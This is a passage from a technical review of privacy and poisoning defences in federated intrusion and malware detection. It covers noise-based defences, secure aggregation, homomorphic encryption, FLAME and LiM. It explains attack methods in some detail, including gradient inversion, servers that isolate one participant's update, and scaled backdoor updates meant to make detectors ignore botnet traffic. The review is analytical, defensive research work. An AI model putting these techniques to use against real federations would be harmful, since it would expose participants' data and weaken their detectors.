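Before training, FedDef had a privacy score of about 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 for fixed noise, the next best defence. A higher score means that the recovered record is further from the original. At the recommended setting, the largest drop in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, on UNSW-NB15. Training took 35% longer. The accuracy comparison slightly favours the other defences because Chen and colleagues report the best of five runs for each of them but the average for FedDef.

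However, the privacy scores come from single records and the accuracy from batches of 1,000. The terms conflict most for a single record, so a participant who trained on one record at a time might lose more accuracy.

The score may also exaggerate FedDef's advantage over noise. Most scaled traffic values are close to zero, so an attacker who learned nothing and guessed zero for every continuous feature would still get a fairly low score. In Chen and colleagues' KDD99 example, the record recovered through the noise had zero bytes sent and received, while the original had a scaled value of 0.000201 for bytes sent and zero for bytes received. This difference adds almost nothing to the score, but the recovered zeros could easily be guesses. FedDef pushes recovered records away from the original, which raises the score. Without a score for guessing, we can't tell how much of the difference between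 FedDef and noise reflects better protection.

The noise baseline is not a fair test of differential privacy either, because Chen and colleagues state no clipping limit or privacy budget. Without a clipping limit to bound each record's influence, a fixed amount of noise provides no differential privacy guarantee. Their results show how one level of noise performed against the attacks they tried.

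In the evasion tests, Kitsune detected every altered record that the attacker had recovered from updates protected by FedDef. When the attacker used PGD, the shared network classified 57% to 75% of these records correctly, compared with 0% to 47% under fixed noise and none without a defence. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raised FedDef's result to 91% to 100%. FedDef failed in one of the tests with generated benign records, on CIC-IDS2017, where the generated records still evaded the shared network.

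These results mainly confirm that the recovered records were poor. Before the attacker altered them, they had average anomaly scores between 0.77 and 1.24 on Kitsune, far above its alarm thresholds of 0.08 to 0.35, so small changes could not make them look normal. An attacker who started with their own malicious traffic would avoid this problem, so FedDef protects a participant's records but does not make the detector harder to evade.

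### PEFID's blurred features and softened labels

PEFID defends against the attack that Hitaj and colleagues introduced, in which a participant trains a generator on the global model. Each participant runs both parts of the defence during local training.

The first part blurs the features that the network computes internally. It adapts PRECODE, a module that *PRECODE* (2021) introduced as a general defence against gradient inversion. For each internal feature, the module computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $s$, then passes on a random value instead of the exact one. In PEFID, this value is

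$$z = \mu + e\,s + n$$

where $e$ is a random number from a standard bell curve and $n$ is a little extra noise with a variance of 0.01. A penalty with weight $\beta$ pulls the distribution of $z$ towards a standard bell curve, so that less detail about the record gets through.

PEFID adjusts this weight as training progresses:

$$\beta_t = \left(1 + \eta\,\frac{L_{t-1} - L_t}{L_t}\right)\beta_{t-1}$$

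where $L_t$ is the current classification error and $\eta$ is 0.05. If the error falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the weight rises by 1%. If the error rises, the weight falls, and the model concentrates on classification again.

The second part softens the labels. With six classes, a record's true class starts at 0.9 and each other class at 0.02, instead of 1 and 0. Every five rounds, the participant checks how confidently the global model classifies its records and adjusts these values. The softer labels are meant to weaken the effect of the attacker's false labels, which make the victim correct the model in ever more detail. In one test, the victim's value for its own class fell from 0.9 to 0.71 and its value for the attacker's false label rose from 0.02 to 0.16, so the victim corrected the model less forcefully.

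Jin and colleagues compared PEFID with noise and with adversarial training, which adds generated records to each participant's data. The table gives their results on CICIDS2018, where the attacker held web attacks and the target was infiltration traffic.

| Defence | Synthetic records assigned to the target class | Detector accuracy | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 63.4% | 26.3 |
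| Noise, budget 0.1 | 9.2% | 55.3% | 26.8 |
| Noise, budget 0.7 | 17.0% | 59.3% | 26.7 |
| Adversarial training, 20% generated records | 15.7% | 61.4% | 41.9 |
| Adversarial training, 50% generated records | 14.7% | 57.8% | 52.6 |
| PEFID | 12.2% | 59.8% | 29.4 |

Assigning records at random to the seven classes would put about 14% in the target class. The attack's success is close to this figure under every defence, so the differences between them are little evidence that one protects privacy better than another. PEFID's accuracy is only half a percentage point above that of noise with a budget of 0.7. Adversarial training with fewer generated records was the most accurate defence, but it took much longer. PEFID also reduced the attack's success in the other tests, including those with mixed classes, where it fell from 78.7% to 17.5% and from 53.8% to 11.9%.

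Jin and colleagues describe this noise as protection for a group of records, but do not say whether the budget covers one round or the whole training, which leaves the guarantee unclear. The budget cannot cover a participant's entire contribution. Each participant held one class of traffic, so the detector could learn to recognise bot traffic only from the participant that held it. Under a total budget of 0.1, the detector would have to behave almost the same without that participant, and so would almost never recognise bot traffic. The same applies to all seven classes, so the detector could not have been 55.3% accurate.

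### Attacks built for the defence

Differential privacy's guarantee applies even to attacks not yet invented, as long as the software adds the noise correctly. A defence supported only by experiments has been shown to resist just the attacks tested, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to get around it.

PRECODE, a module that adds randomness inside the network, cut the success rate of a known attack on medical images from 99% to zero in its original tests. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, then used the division method on the first layer to recover images perfectly from a fully connected network protected by PRECODE. The module sat later in the network, so its randomness changed the error signal that reached the first layer, but the division cancels that signal out.

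Balunović and colleagues defeated Soteria by ignoring the gradient of the protected layer and matching the rest. An attacker who does not know which layer is protected can try each in turn. Every gradient in these tests came from a single image. The networks were most vulnerable early in training, so Balunović and colleagues recommend testing defences throughout training.

*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) argues that an attacker cannot bypass PRECODE in the way it can bypass Soteria. But *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) describes a very similar attack that weakened PRECODE's protection by matching only the gradients of the layers before the random values enter. Moving the PRECODE module closer to the input would expose fewer layers to this attack.

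PEFID has the same weakness in principle, because its extra noise enters at the same point as PRECODE's. If a fully connected layer comes before the module, the division method should still recover a record that is the only one to activate a neuron. Jin and colleagues did not test gradient inversion. In their one adapted attack, the attacker switched off PEFID in its own training, which raised the attack's success only from 12.2% to 13.5%. This is a reasonable check, but they did not adapt the attacker's generator to the blurring in everyone else's training.

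No published attack appears to be designed for FedDef, though its label term suggests one. The defence gives the true class the smallest value in the substitute label, so an attacker who knows this could pick the smallest recovered value instead of the largest. On KDD99, the ordinary attack identified 1% of labels, while random guessing among 23 classes would identify about 4%. A success rate below chance means that the recovered labels still contain information about the true ones, so the adapted attack might work. With two classes, the ordinary attack already recovers 92% to 97% of labels before training, so no adaptation is needed.

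### Tuning the noise

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, point out that gradients shrink as a model improves, so fixed noise that was modest at first eventually overwhelms them. Their method, NODE, scales the noise to the gradient and adds it only at right angles to the gradient, so the update keeps its full component in the gradient's direction. At the setting they call 0.2, the noise is about five times as long as the gradient.

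They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs against five attacks. The table includes the average result and the result for CI-Net, a generative attack. Similarity is close to 1 when the recovered image matches the original and close to 0 when it does not.

| Defence | Model accuracy | Similarity, average of five attacks | Similarity, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Pruning, 90% removed | 89.7% | 0.22 | 0.85 |
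| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary noise, lower level | 87.1% | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary noise, higher level | 85.1% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| NODE, setting 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Pruning did well against three older attacks, with similarities below 0.04, but failed against CI-Net. The effectiveness of ordinary noise depended heavily on the noise level. NODE did well on both accuracy and privacy, but Ren and Zhang tested it only on images and against existing attacks.

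They also claim that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as a corresponding level of ordinary noise, provided that no record's gradient is much longer than the average. This does not hold for the method they describe. If $g$ is the true gradient and $g'$ the one the participant sends, noise at right angles to $g$ means that

$$g' \cdot g = \lVert g \rVert^2$$

An attacker can compute the gradient of any candidate record and check whether it satisfies this equation. If the update is based on one record, the true record always passes, and a wrong one passes only by coincidence. For a batch, the attacker would need to know the other records, but differential privacy must protect a record even from an attacker who does. The test could be more useful against network traffic than against photographs, because an attacker can list plausible port scans but is unlikely to guess every pixel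 of a photograph.

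## Defences that encrypt the updates

Cryptography lets the server combine the updates without reading any of them. Noise protects records by making the updates less accurate, whereas with cryptography the global model is almost the same as it would be without protection. In secure aggregation, participants mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. In homomorphic encryption, the server adds the updates while they are still encrypted.

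### Masks that cancel out

Suppose participants A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1 for one parameter of their updates. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Value | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 5 + 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | − 5 + 9 | 11 |
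| C | 1 | − 2 − 9 | −10 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 11 and −10 and learns only that the values add up to 12. For a real detector, the participants do this for every parameter.

Masks this small would still give something away, because a very large number could come only from a large value. Real protocols prevent this by letting numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, write the masked value as

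$$x_i + K_i \bmod p, \qquad \sum_i K_i = 0$$

where $x_i$ is participant $i$'s value, $K_i$ the total of its masks and $p$ a number larger than any possible sum. If $p$ is 100, C sends 90 instead of −10, and the server's total of 112 wraps around to 12. When the masks are random numbers from 0 to 99, C is equally likely to send any number in that range, whatever its value.

If C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks, the server receives only the masked values from A and B, 11 and 11. These add up to 22, but A and B's real values add up to 11. The other 11 comes from the masks they share with C, which no longer cancel out. In a federation of phones or home routers, this could happen in almost every round.

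Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a solution in 2017. Before sending anything, each participant splits the secret behind its masks into pieces and gives one to every other participant. A large enough group can reconstruct the secret, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. When C drops out, A and B send the server their pieces of C's secret, and the server calculates the leftover masks and subtracts them.

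This creates a new risk, because C's message may just be late, or the server may falsely report that it never arrived. A server that had both C's −10 and its masks could work out C's value of 1. Each participant therefore adds a private mask of its own. If C's private mask were 6, it would send −4 instead of −10. The others help the server remove the private mask of a participant that stayed, or the pairwise masks of one that left, but never both for the same participant.

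### Adding numbers without decrypting them

In homomorphic encryption, participants encrypt their updates with a public key, which anyone may know. Only the matching private key can decrypt them. The server calculates with the encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, and whoever holds the private key decrypts the result.

Paillier, a scheme from 1999, works for addition. It encrypts a number $m$ as

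$$c = g^m\, r^n \bmod n^2$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes, $g$ is a public number and $r$ is a new random number each time. Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of $g$, so the result decrypts to the sum of the original numbers. For example, with $n = 15$ and $g = 16$, the values 4, 7 and 1 could become 173, 169 and 88. The server multiplies these and keeps the remainder after division by 225, which is 206. The private key decrypts 206 to 12. In practice, $n$ has hundreds of digits, and the random $r$ stops the server from encrypting its guesses and comparing them with what it received.

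Paillier can't multiply two encrypted numbers. Averaging updates doesn't require this, but training an encrypted model does. Lattice schemes can both add and multiply encrypted numbers. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026) describe the main ones in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*. CKKS, the usual choice for machine learning, calculates with approximate decimals, while BFV uses exact whole numbers. Both can pack many values into one ciphertext, which saves time and space. Small errors build up in the ciphertext with each calculation, and a computationally intensive step called bootstrapping reduces them.

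The protection depends on who has the private key. If the server has it, encryption protects the updates from eavesdroppers but not from the server. In one Paillier design that Yıldırım and colleagues criticise, all participants have the same key, so the server can read everyone's updates if just one participant colludes with it. Participants can instead each hold a share of the key and decrypt the sum together. This is safer, but if decryption needs every share, one absent participant can block it.

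### The mathematical problems underneath

Paillier's security depends on the hardness of the decisional composite residuosity problem, which is, roughly, to tell whether a number is the remainder of some $n$-th power after division by $n^2$. Anyone who can factor $n$ into its two primes can solve this problem.

The masks in secure aggregation usually come from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two participants agree on a secret even though the server can read their messages. Its security depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms, which means finding what power a known number was raised to, given only the remainder when the result is divided by another known number.

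The security of CKKS and BFV depends on the ring learning with errors problem. The attacker has many equations involving a secret, but each contains a small random error, so the usual ways of solving them fail.

A large enough quantum computer could factor $n$ and compute discrete logarithms, so a server could store today's Paillier ciphertexts and decrypt them years later. No efficient quantum method is known for solving ring learning with errors.

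### What encryption costs

Chen and colleagues timed one participant training their KDD99 detector for 100 epochs. Training took 30,421 seconds (almost eight and a half hours) with Paillier encryption and 200 seconds with FedDef, their method of training on substitute records. Memory use was about the same. They used a Python library, and faster software would narrow the gap.

Paillier also makes updates much larger. If $n$ has 2,048 bits, each ciphertext takes up 512 bytes, compared with four for an unencrypted parameter. The 16,505 parameters of the KDD99 detector would grow from 66 kilobytes to about 8.5 megabytes if the participant encrypted each one separately.

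*EdgeDetect* (Mohammad, 2026) reports that Paillier added only 156.4 milliseconds per round to a federated intrusion detector for small networked devices, whereas Chen and colleagues' measurement works out at about 300 seconds per epoch. However, Mohammad does not make clear how many numbers the participant encrypted in that time, and elsewhere gives an encryption time of less than a second for just 35 values. If the 156.4 milliseconds also refer to 35 values, encrypting the KDD99 detector at the same speed would take about 74 seconds per round.

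Training on an encrypted model takes participants much more computation than encrypting only their finished updates. Yıldırım and colleagues cite a report that training one image network this way took up to a week. Secure aggregation needs less computation because participants mostly generate random numbers and add them. Kerkouche and colleagues describe its computational overhead as small.

### Detectors that use encryption

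EdgeDetect reduces each parameter's change to +1 or −1 before encrypting it. On CIC-IDS2017, with benign traffic and six types of attack, Mohammad reports 98.0% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for ordinary federated averaging. Each participant sends 14 megabytes per round instead of 450.

The design is meant to protect participants from an honest-but-curious server, but in the published algorithm the server creates the keys and keeps the private one. The server is supposed to decrypt only the sum of the updates, but it could also decrypt each one. Giving the private key to a party other than the server would fix this.

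The reported reduction in communication is also doubtful. Sending one bit per parameter instead of 32, without encryption, would account for the fall from 450 to 14 megabytes. But the algorithm then encrypts every +1 or −1 separately, which turns each bit into 4,096 bits. An update of 450 megabytes would also hold about 112 million parameters, while the neural network that Mohammad describes has about 13,000. Mohammad also attributes the 98.0% accuracy to a random forest, which has no gradients to compress. EdgeDetect is therefore weak evidence that encrypted detection adds little overhead.

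Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Dam and Legay (2022), in *Symbolic analysis meets federated learning to enhance malware identifier*, classify malware into families by the system calls a program can make and how those calls depend on each other. They keep the private key from the server and give it to a different participant in each round. The other participants encrypt their parameters for the key holder and send them to the server, which adds them up and passes on only the sum. The key holder decrypts the sum and distributes the new model. This protects individual updates from honest-but-curious parties, as long as the server and the current key holder do not cooperate.

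The test used three participants and 2,260 malware samples from 15 families. The system reached 84.96% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for central training, a difference of one file in a test set of 226. The paper gives no running times.

In a second version, participants share only the part of the model that turns a program's behaviour into features, and each keeps its own classifier. Accuracy was similar, between 83.63% and 85.84%. This version could also protect labels, because participants never share the last layer, which reveals labels most directly.

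Challa (2026) also used homomorphic encryption in *Secure and Resilient Federated Learning for Malware Classification* and reached 97.76% accuracy, the same as an unencrypted model trained centrally.

For industrial networks, Kamali Poorazad, Benzaïd and Taleb (2025), in *Towards Securing IIoT*, propose DyHFL, an anomaly detector that encrypts model parameters to protect them from anyone who intercepts the connection or takes over the server. They chose homomorphic encryption because adding noise lowers accuracy and because multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data, needs constant communication. On three industrial datasets, they report higher accuracy and lower communication overhead than the systems they compared it with. These gains may come more from how DyHFL chooses participants for each round, by their speed and amount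 of data, so that slow machines do not hold up training.

*Federated Learning for Malicious Domain Detection via Privacy-Preserving DNS Traffic Analysis* (Mangi, Rajper and colleagues, April 2026) describes a detector for malicious domain names. Each organisation computes features from its own records of domain lookups, such as the characters in a name and the timing of requests, then trains a small neural network on them and sends a masked update. An honest-but-curious server can recover only the sum of the updates, and it can add noise to protect participants from each other. The federated detectors performed nearly as well as central training, and one version reached the target accuracy of 99.5%.

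All these systems should have high accuracy, because the server computes almost the same average as it would without encryption. This accuracy is not evidence of privacy, because the average itself may reveal something about the participants.

### What the sums reveal over many rounds

Sometimes a single sum is enough. If 50 EdgeDetect participants each send +1 or −1 for a parameter and the sum is 50, they all sent +1. More often, the server has to compare sums from different rounds. Suppose that A, B and C still hold 4, 7 and 1, but only two of them take part in each round:

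$$A + B = 11, \qquad B + C = 8, \qquad A + C = 5$$

These equations have only one solution, so the server recovers all three values without breaking any encryption.

In real training, the updates change from round to round, so such equations hold only approximately. Solving them separately for thousands of parameters accumulates small errors. Kerkouche and colleagues therefore reduce each update to one number that indicates whether the participant trained on a particular record. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol and knows who took part in each round.

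1. The server takes the current global model and trains it on similar data of its own, sometimes with the target record and sometimes without it.
2. It trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of update apart. The classifier multiplies each parameter of an update by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.
3. It applies the same weights to the sum of the participants' updates. Because the score is itself a weighted sum, this gives the total of the participants' scores.
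4. After many rounds with different participants, it has enough totals to estimate each participant's score and decide who has the record.

The test of the attack used images and 50 participants, five of whom had the target record. Each of the 300 rounds included ten participants. The attack's F1 score peaked at 79% in one setting and 86% in another. Naming all 50 participants as holders of the record would have scored 18%, so the server learned a lot about individual participants from sums alone. The attack generally needed about 100 rounds to become reliable.

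The conditions favoured the attack, because the server's own data came from the same source as the participants' data and some participants had as few as 25 images. The attack grew weaker with more participants or more data per participant. A company might train its detector on hundreds of thousands of flows, and one flow would hardly change the update. A flood attack that produced thousands of those flows should leave a much clearer trace, but Kerkouche and colleagues did not test this.

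Their conclusion that secure aggregation provides "very limited privacy guarantees in practice" is too broad for a small federation of companies. If the same ten companies take part in every round, the server only sees the sum of all ten updates and cannot separate their contributions. Designs that change the participants from round to round, such as DyHFL, give the server sums over different groups, which it needs to separate the contributions, and participants dropping out has the same effect.

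### Servers that send different models

A malicious server can isolate one participant's update without waiting for useful equations. It sends that participant the real model and everyone else an altered one that makes their updates close to zero. If B and C contribute nothing, the sum of 4 is A's value. Kerkouche and colleagues describe several attacks of this kind.

Detectors that begin with a fully connected layer and ReLU could be vulnerable. The server can send every participant except the target a model with that layer's biases set so low that no record activates any of its neurons. Those participants' gradients for the layer are then zero, so the sum contains only the target's gradients, even though the masks work as intended. If only one of the target's records activates a neuron, the division method recovers that record exactly.

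Some of these attacks work only when participants take a single training step before replying. They also leave evidence, because participants hold different models when they should all have the same one. Participants could detect this by comparing short fingerprints of the models they received, as long as the server could not alter the fingerprints. Kerkouche and colleagues point to cryptographic checks that can prove whether the server combined the updates correctly, though these require more computation.

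### Encrypting the global model too

Encrypting the updates does not protect against an attacker who needs only the global model. In most of these systems, every participant receives that model unencrypted. A participant can use it to look for intrusions or malware that the detector misses, test whether a record was in the training data, or train a generator to imitate another participant's traffic. Training with encryption produces almost the same model as training without it, so these attacks work about as well in either case.

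In October 2026, Yıldırım and colleagues proposed keeping the global model encrypted throughout training and adding noise only when someone needs to see it.

1. Each participant creates a share of the private key, and together they create a public key for CKKS.
2. The server sends out the encrypted global model. Participants train it on their own data without decrypting it and return encrypted updates, which the server averages.
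3. To check progress, the server makes a copy of the model and adds noise to it. The participants decrypt the copy together, while training continues on the version without noise.
4. At the end, the server adds noise to the final model, and the participants decrypt it for use.

When noise is the only defence, each participant adds it in every round, and training continues from a noisy model each time. Yıldırım and colleagues compared the two approaches on handwriting samples from 100 people, with five taking part in each of 500 rounds. The table gives the model's error on test data, where lower is better and random guessing would give about 4.1. The privacy budget is estimated from how well membership inference worked.

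| Noise level | Method | Test error | Estimated budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Noise only | 1.00 | 9.13 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training, model decrypted every round | 0.86 | 8.43 |
| 0.02 | Encrypted training, model decrypted once at the end | 0.86 | 6.02 |
| 0.07 | Noise only | 2.37 | 7.26 |
| 0.07 | Encrypted training, model decrypted once at the end | 1.09 | 4.32 |

Combining encryption with noise was more accurate and leaked less than noise alone at both noise levels. At the higher level, its error was less than half as large. Much of the privacy gain comes from limiting colluding participants to noisy averages during training. With noise alone, they can isolate one person's noisy update whenever that person takes part.

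The budgets are estimates from particular attacks, so a better attack could reveal more. A budget of 4.32 would be weak even if it were guaranteed. The design also assumes that the server does not collude with any participant. The server knows what noise it added, so a colluding participant could subtract that noise from the decrypted model.

Yıldırım and colleagues trained without encryption and separately simulated the errors it would cause, because estimating the budget took 4,000 training runs, which would have been impractical with encryption. The simulated errors made little difference after the early rounds. The method might be more practical for a traffic detector, because their image network has about 870,000 parameters, over 50 times as many as the KDD99 detector. But every participant must be present to decrypt the model, which is easier to arrange for ten companies than for thousands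 of home routers.

The final noise limits what the model reveals about its training data, but a malicious participant can still use its decrypted copy to look for attacks the detector misses.

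## Hiding updates and catching poisoned ones

Secure aggregation and encryption stop the server from reading any participant's update, which also makes it hard for the server to reject a malicious one. In a poisoning attack, a participant sends a manipulated update, or trains on manipulated data, to damage the global model or plant a hidden error in it. Suppose A, B and C again hold the values 4, 7 and 1, but C sends 301 instead of 1. The server can recover only the total, 312. It may be able to flag that total as abnormal, but it can't tell which participant caused it. If C sends 3 instead, the total is 14, which gives no sign of manipulation.

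Detectors are a natural target for poisoning, since malware authors gain directly if a detector learns to ignore their traffic. Some are also well placed to try it, because a botnet operator already controls devices in the homes whose traffic trains the detector.

### How attackers poison a detector

The crudest kind of poisoning is meant to make the detector useless. Nawshin, Arnal and colleagues (2024) studied it on Android malware in *Assessing the Effect of Model Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, using 6,961 malicious and 6,966 benign apps with antivirus scans from 2022 and 2023. In their attack, malicious participants train a copy of the global model as usual, then reverse the signs of the weights in some layers, enlarge them, and add random noise to other layers. The server averages the altered weights with those from the other participants, and the researchers conclude that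 this degrades the detector.

A server that can read each local model can counter this attack simply by testing every model on labelled records and rejecting those that perform badly. The test does not work against a backdoor, which makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer on particular inputs and behave normally on all others. A malware author might use a backdoor to make a detector miss one botnet while catching everything else.

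In 2020 Nguyen, Rieger, Miettinen and Sadeghi described a backdoor attack on federated intrusion detection for IoT devices. The attacker adds malicious traffic to the training data and keeps the poisoned models similar to those from honest participants. DÏoT, for example, is vulnerable because it trains on traffic that is assumed to be benign. If Mirai's packets appear often enough during training, the detector learns to classify them as normal and raises no alarm. The attacker may not need to control a gateway, because an infected camera could send the packets while the gateway is collecting training data.

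Averaging dilutes a poisoned update, but an attacker can compensate by scaling it up. If ten participants have equal weight, an attacker who multiplies its change by ten moves the global model as far as it would if it were the only participant. A more careful attacker also limits the change during training so that the poisoned model does not stand out.

### FLAME, step by step

Several of the same researchers later developed a defence called *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021). A poisoned model can differ from honest ones in direction, in size or in neither, and FLAME has a separate step for each case.

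1. The server uses the cosine distance to compare the directions of the local models, pair by pair. A clustering algorithm looks for one group that contains more than half of the participants. The server drops every model outside that group.
2. The server measures how far each local model has moved from the previous global model and takes the median of these distances. It shortens any remaining change that is longer than the median.
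3. It averages the remaining models and adds random noise to the result.

If $G$ is the previous global model, $W_i$ a local model, $e_i$ the distance between them and $S$ the median distance, the shortened model and the standard deviation of the noise are

$$W_i' = G + (W_i - G)\,\min\left(1, \frac{S}{e_i}\right), \qquad \sigma = \lambda S$$

where $\lambda$ is a setting, 0.01 for intrusion detection.

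Suppose five participants' models have moved by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 4.0, and the server drops the one that moved by 1.3 because it points in a different direction. The median of all five distances is 1.1, so the server multiplies the change of 4.0 by 1.1/4.0, or 0.275, and leaves the other three unchanged. It then averages the four changes and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.011 to each parameter of the average.

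The server counts dropped models when it calculates the median, which keeps the limit within the range of honest values as long as most participants are honest. It weights all models equally rather than by number of records, because an attacker could falsely claim to have a million records.

The server needs to add only a little noise if it first drops outliers and scales down large changes. In a test with 40 malicious participants out of 100, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which reduced the detector's accuracy to 54.2%. With the other two steps done first, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

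### Results on IoT traffic

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on the kind of detector DÏoT uses, with traffic from 78 devices of 24 types. The backdoors were meant to make the detector accept 13 kinds of Mirai attack. The table shows the results for an attack that both limits and enlarges the poisoned change. Backdoor success is the share of the chosen attack traffic that the detector accepted as benign.

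| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Krum (keeps the models closest to their neighbours) | 100% | 84.0% |
| Median of each parameter | 0% | 87.7% |
| Clipping and noise only | 14.8% | 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0% | 99.8% |

The first row shows why a backdoor is hard to notice. The poisoned detector made mistakes only on the attacker's traffic. Three other published filters also let the backdoor through every time. The median removed it but made the detector considerably less accurate.

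The researchers also tested FLAME against attacks designed to defeat it. In one test, 80 of 200 participants were malicious, and each used a different share of poisoned data so that their models filled the gap between the honest group and the obvious outliers. The clustering step failed completely, and with clustering alone the backdoor had a 100% success rate. Adding clipping and noise reduced that rate to zero. FLAME can therefore work even when it fails to identify the attackers, because a poisoned model that closely resembles the honest ones has less effect.

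Nguyen and colleagues support FLAME with a mathematical argument that enough noise makes a model free of backdoors. The argument relies on differential privacy, but the privacy budget for the intrusion detector is 395, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful. The formula they use to set the noise is also a standard result only for budgets below 1. The experiments are good evidence that FLAME stops the attacks tested, but the theorem adds almost nothing to that evidence, and the noise does not protect anyone's records.

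### The honest majority and the unusual participant

FLAME is designed for federations in which attackers control fewer than half of the participants. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the attackers' share to exactly half, FLAME accepted every model, and above half it mostly kept the poisoned ones. In a federation of ten known companies, an attacker would have to compromise five of them. A federation open to any home router is easier to take over, because one attacker can register many false participants.

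The clustering step also drops models that differ from the majority, even if they are honest. In the IoT tests, only 59.5% of the models it dropped were poisoned, so about two in five came from honest participants. This did little harm there, because each detector learned the normal behaviour of one type of device and the honest participants had similar data. It could matter much more in a federation of companies that share labelled attacks. If only one company has recorded a new attack, its model may point in an unusual direction because it has learned from that attack. FLAME would then discard an update the other companies need. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that case.

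### Running the checks on hidden updates

FLAME's server needs every local model in readable form, so an honest-but-curious server could use the models to attack the participants' privacy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built a second version with two servers that must not cooperate.

Each participant splits every parameter into two random-looking shares that add up to the real value. For a value of 4, it might send 37 to one server and −33 to the other. Neither share reveals anything alone. The servers then use secure two-party computation to calculate with the shares without putting them together. This is how they measure the distances, find the majority group, shorten large changes and compute the average.

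Adding numbers is easy with shares, but comparing and sorting them takes many exchanges between the servers. The researchers therefore replaced their clustering algorithm with a simpler one, with almost no loss of accuracy. Even so, the private version took up to about a thousand times as long as the ordinary one. With 100 participants, one round for the largest model, a word predictor with about 20 million parameters, took 22,082 seconds (about six hours), so thirty rounds would take more than a week.

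Nguyen and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because phones are often offline and the server has to wait for them anyway. It should be much shorter for their intrusion detector, which has about 507,000 parameters. The harder requirement may be finding two operators that the participants trust not to collude, because the two servers can read every update if they combine their shares.

### Limiting influence instead of inspecting updates

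LiM, the Android detector in which phones share only the voting weights of a few classifiers, resists poisoning without excluding any phones. Gálvez and colleagues tested it with an attacker controlling 100 of 200 phones. The attacker wanted LiM to accept one malicious app that some of the classifiers already misclassified as clean. The attacker's phones reported weights that favoured those classifiers but stayed as close as possible to honest values.

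If the mistaken classifiers would have 35% of the vote without tampering, the attacker needs to raise their share above 50%.

1. The attacker's phones report 100% for these classifiers and the honest phones report 35%. The average over all phones is 67.5%.
2. The server averages this with its own weights, which it calculates from apps that it trusts. If it also has 35%, the result is about 51%.
3. Each honest phone averages the server's result with its own 35% and gets about 43%. The mistaken classifiers lose the vote, and the phone still flags the app.

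Without the second step, the honest phones would have reached 51% and accepted the app. Gálvez and colleagues credit this design, in which the server's weights have a strong influence and come from trusted data. They add that an attacker has little room to hide a manipulation when there are only a few weights to change.

In the tests, the server's F1 score stayed at about 94% to 96%, as it had without an attack. The phones did less well in some configurations. With a random forest of 200 trees as the reference classifier, their score jumped between 0.4 and 0.6 every second round. These scores cover all apps together. They show that the attack did not damage the detector in general, but they are only indirect evidence about the one app the attacker cared about.

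LiM's approach works well with hidden updates because the server needs only the average of the phones' weights, which secure aggregation could supply without revealing any phone's contribution. The server would still need proof that each phone's weights lie between 0 and 1, since a hidden weight of 50 would overwhelm everyone else's. The approach also depends on a server with plenty of trusted, labelled data, which is easier to obtain for apps than for network traffic.

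### When one defence weakens another

Most researchers test defences against poisoning separately from defences against leaks. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two threats in a single participant who sends manipulated updates and tries to reconstruct other participants' data. The attacker runs gradient inversion on the difference between two successive global models, which encrypting the updates does not hide.

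The manipulated updates slow training, which prolongs the early stage when gradients reveal most. Defences can have the same effect by accident. A server that drops suspicious updates often slows training too, and it combines updates from fewer participants, which makes each one's contribution easier for the attacker to separate.

The experiments used ten participants and two sets of small images, handwritten digits and items of clothing. An unsuitable defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence. Adding more noise tended to make the reconstructions more accurate in the first 20 rounds and less accurate later. Other combinations of attack and defence helped the participants. For example, when the attacker reversed the signs of its update, taking the median of each parameter made the clothing images harder to reconstruct.

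The 10% to 15% improvement may reveal little more about any particular image, because the reconstructions are so rough. On the digits, the attack's average error in the first round was as low as 0.29. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, an entirely black image would have an error of about 0.33, because most of each picture is black. The attack also produces its images with a pretrained network, which may account for some of their quality.

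None of this involved network traffic, but one of the mechanisms does not depend on the type of data. In its basic form, Krum selects the single update closest to its neighbours and uses it as the new global model, so every participant receives one participant's update without averaging. If the detector begins with a fully connected layer, a curious participant could apply the division method directly to that update, although they would not know whose it was.

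Noise added for privacy can also hide poisoned updates. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied backdoors in federations whose participants add noise to their own updates for differential privacy. An attacker who also adds the noise weakens the backdoor but becomes hard to detect, because honest updates vary so much that a poisoned one doesn't stand out. Leaving out the noise keeps the backdoor strong but makes the poisoned update easier for filters to find.

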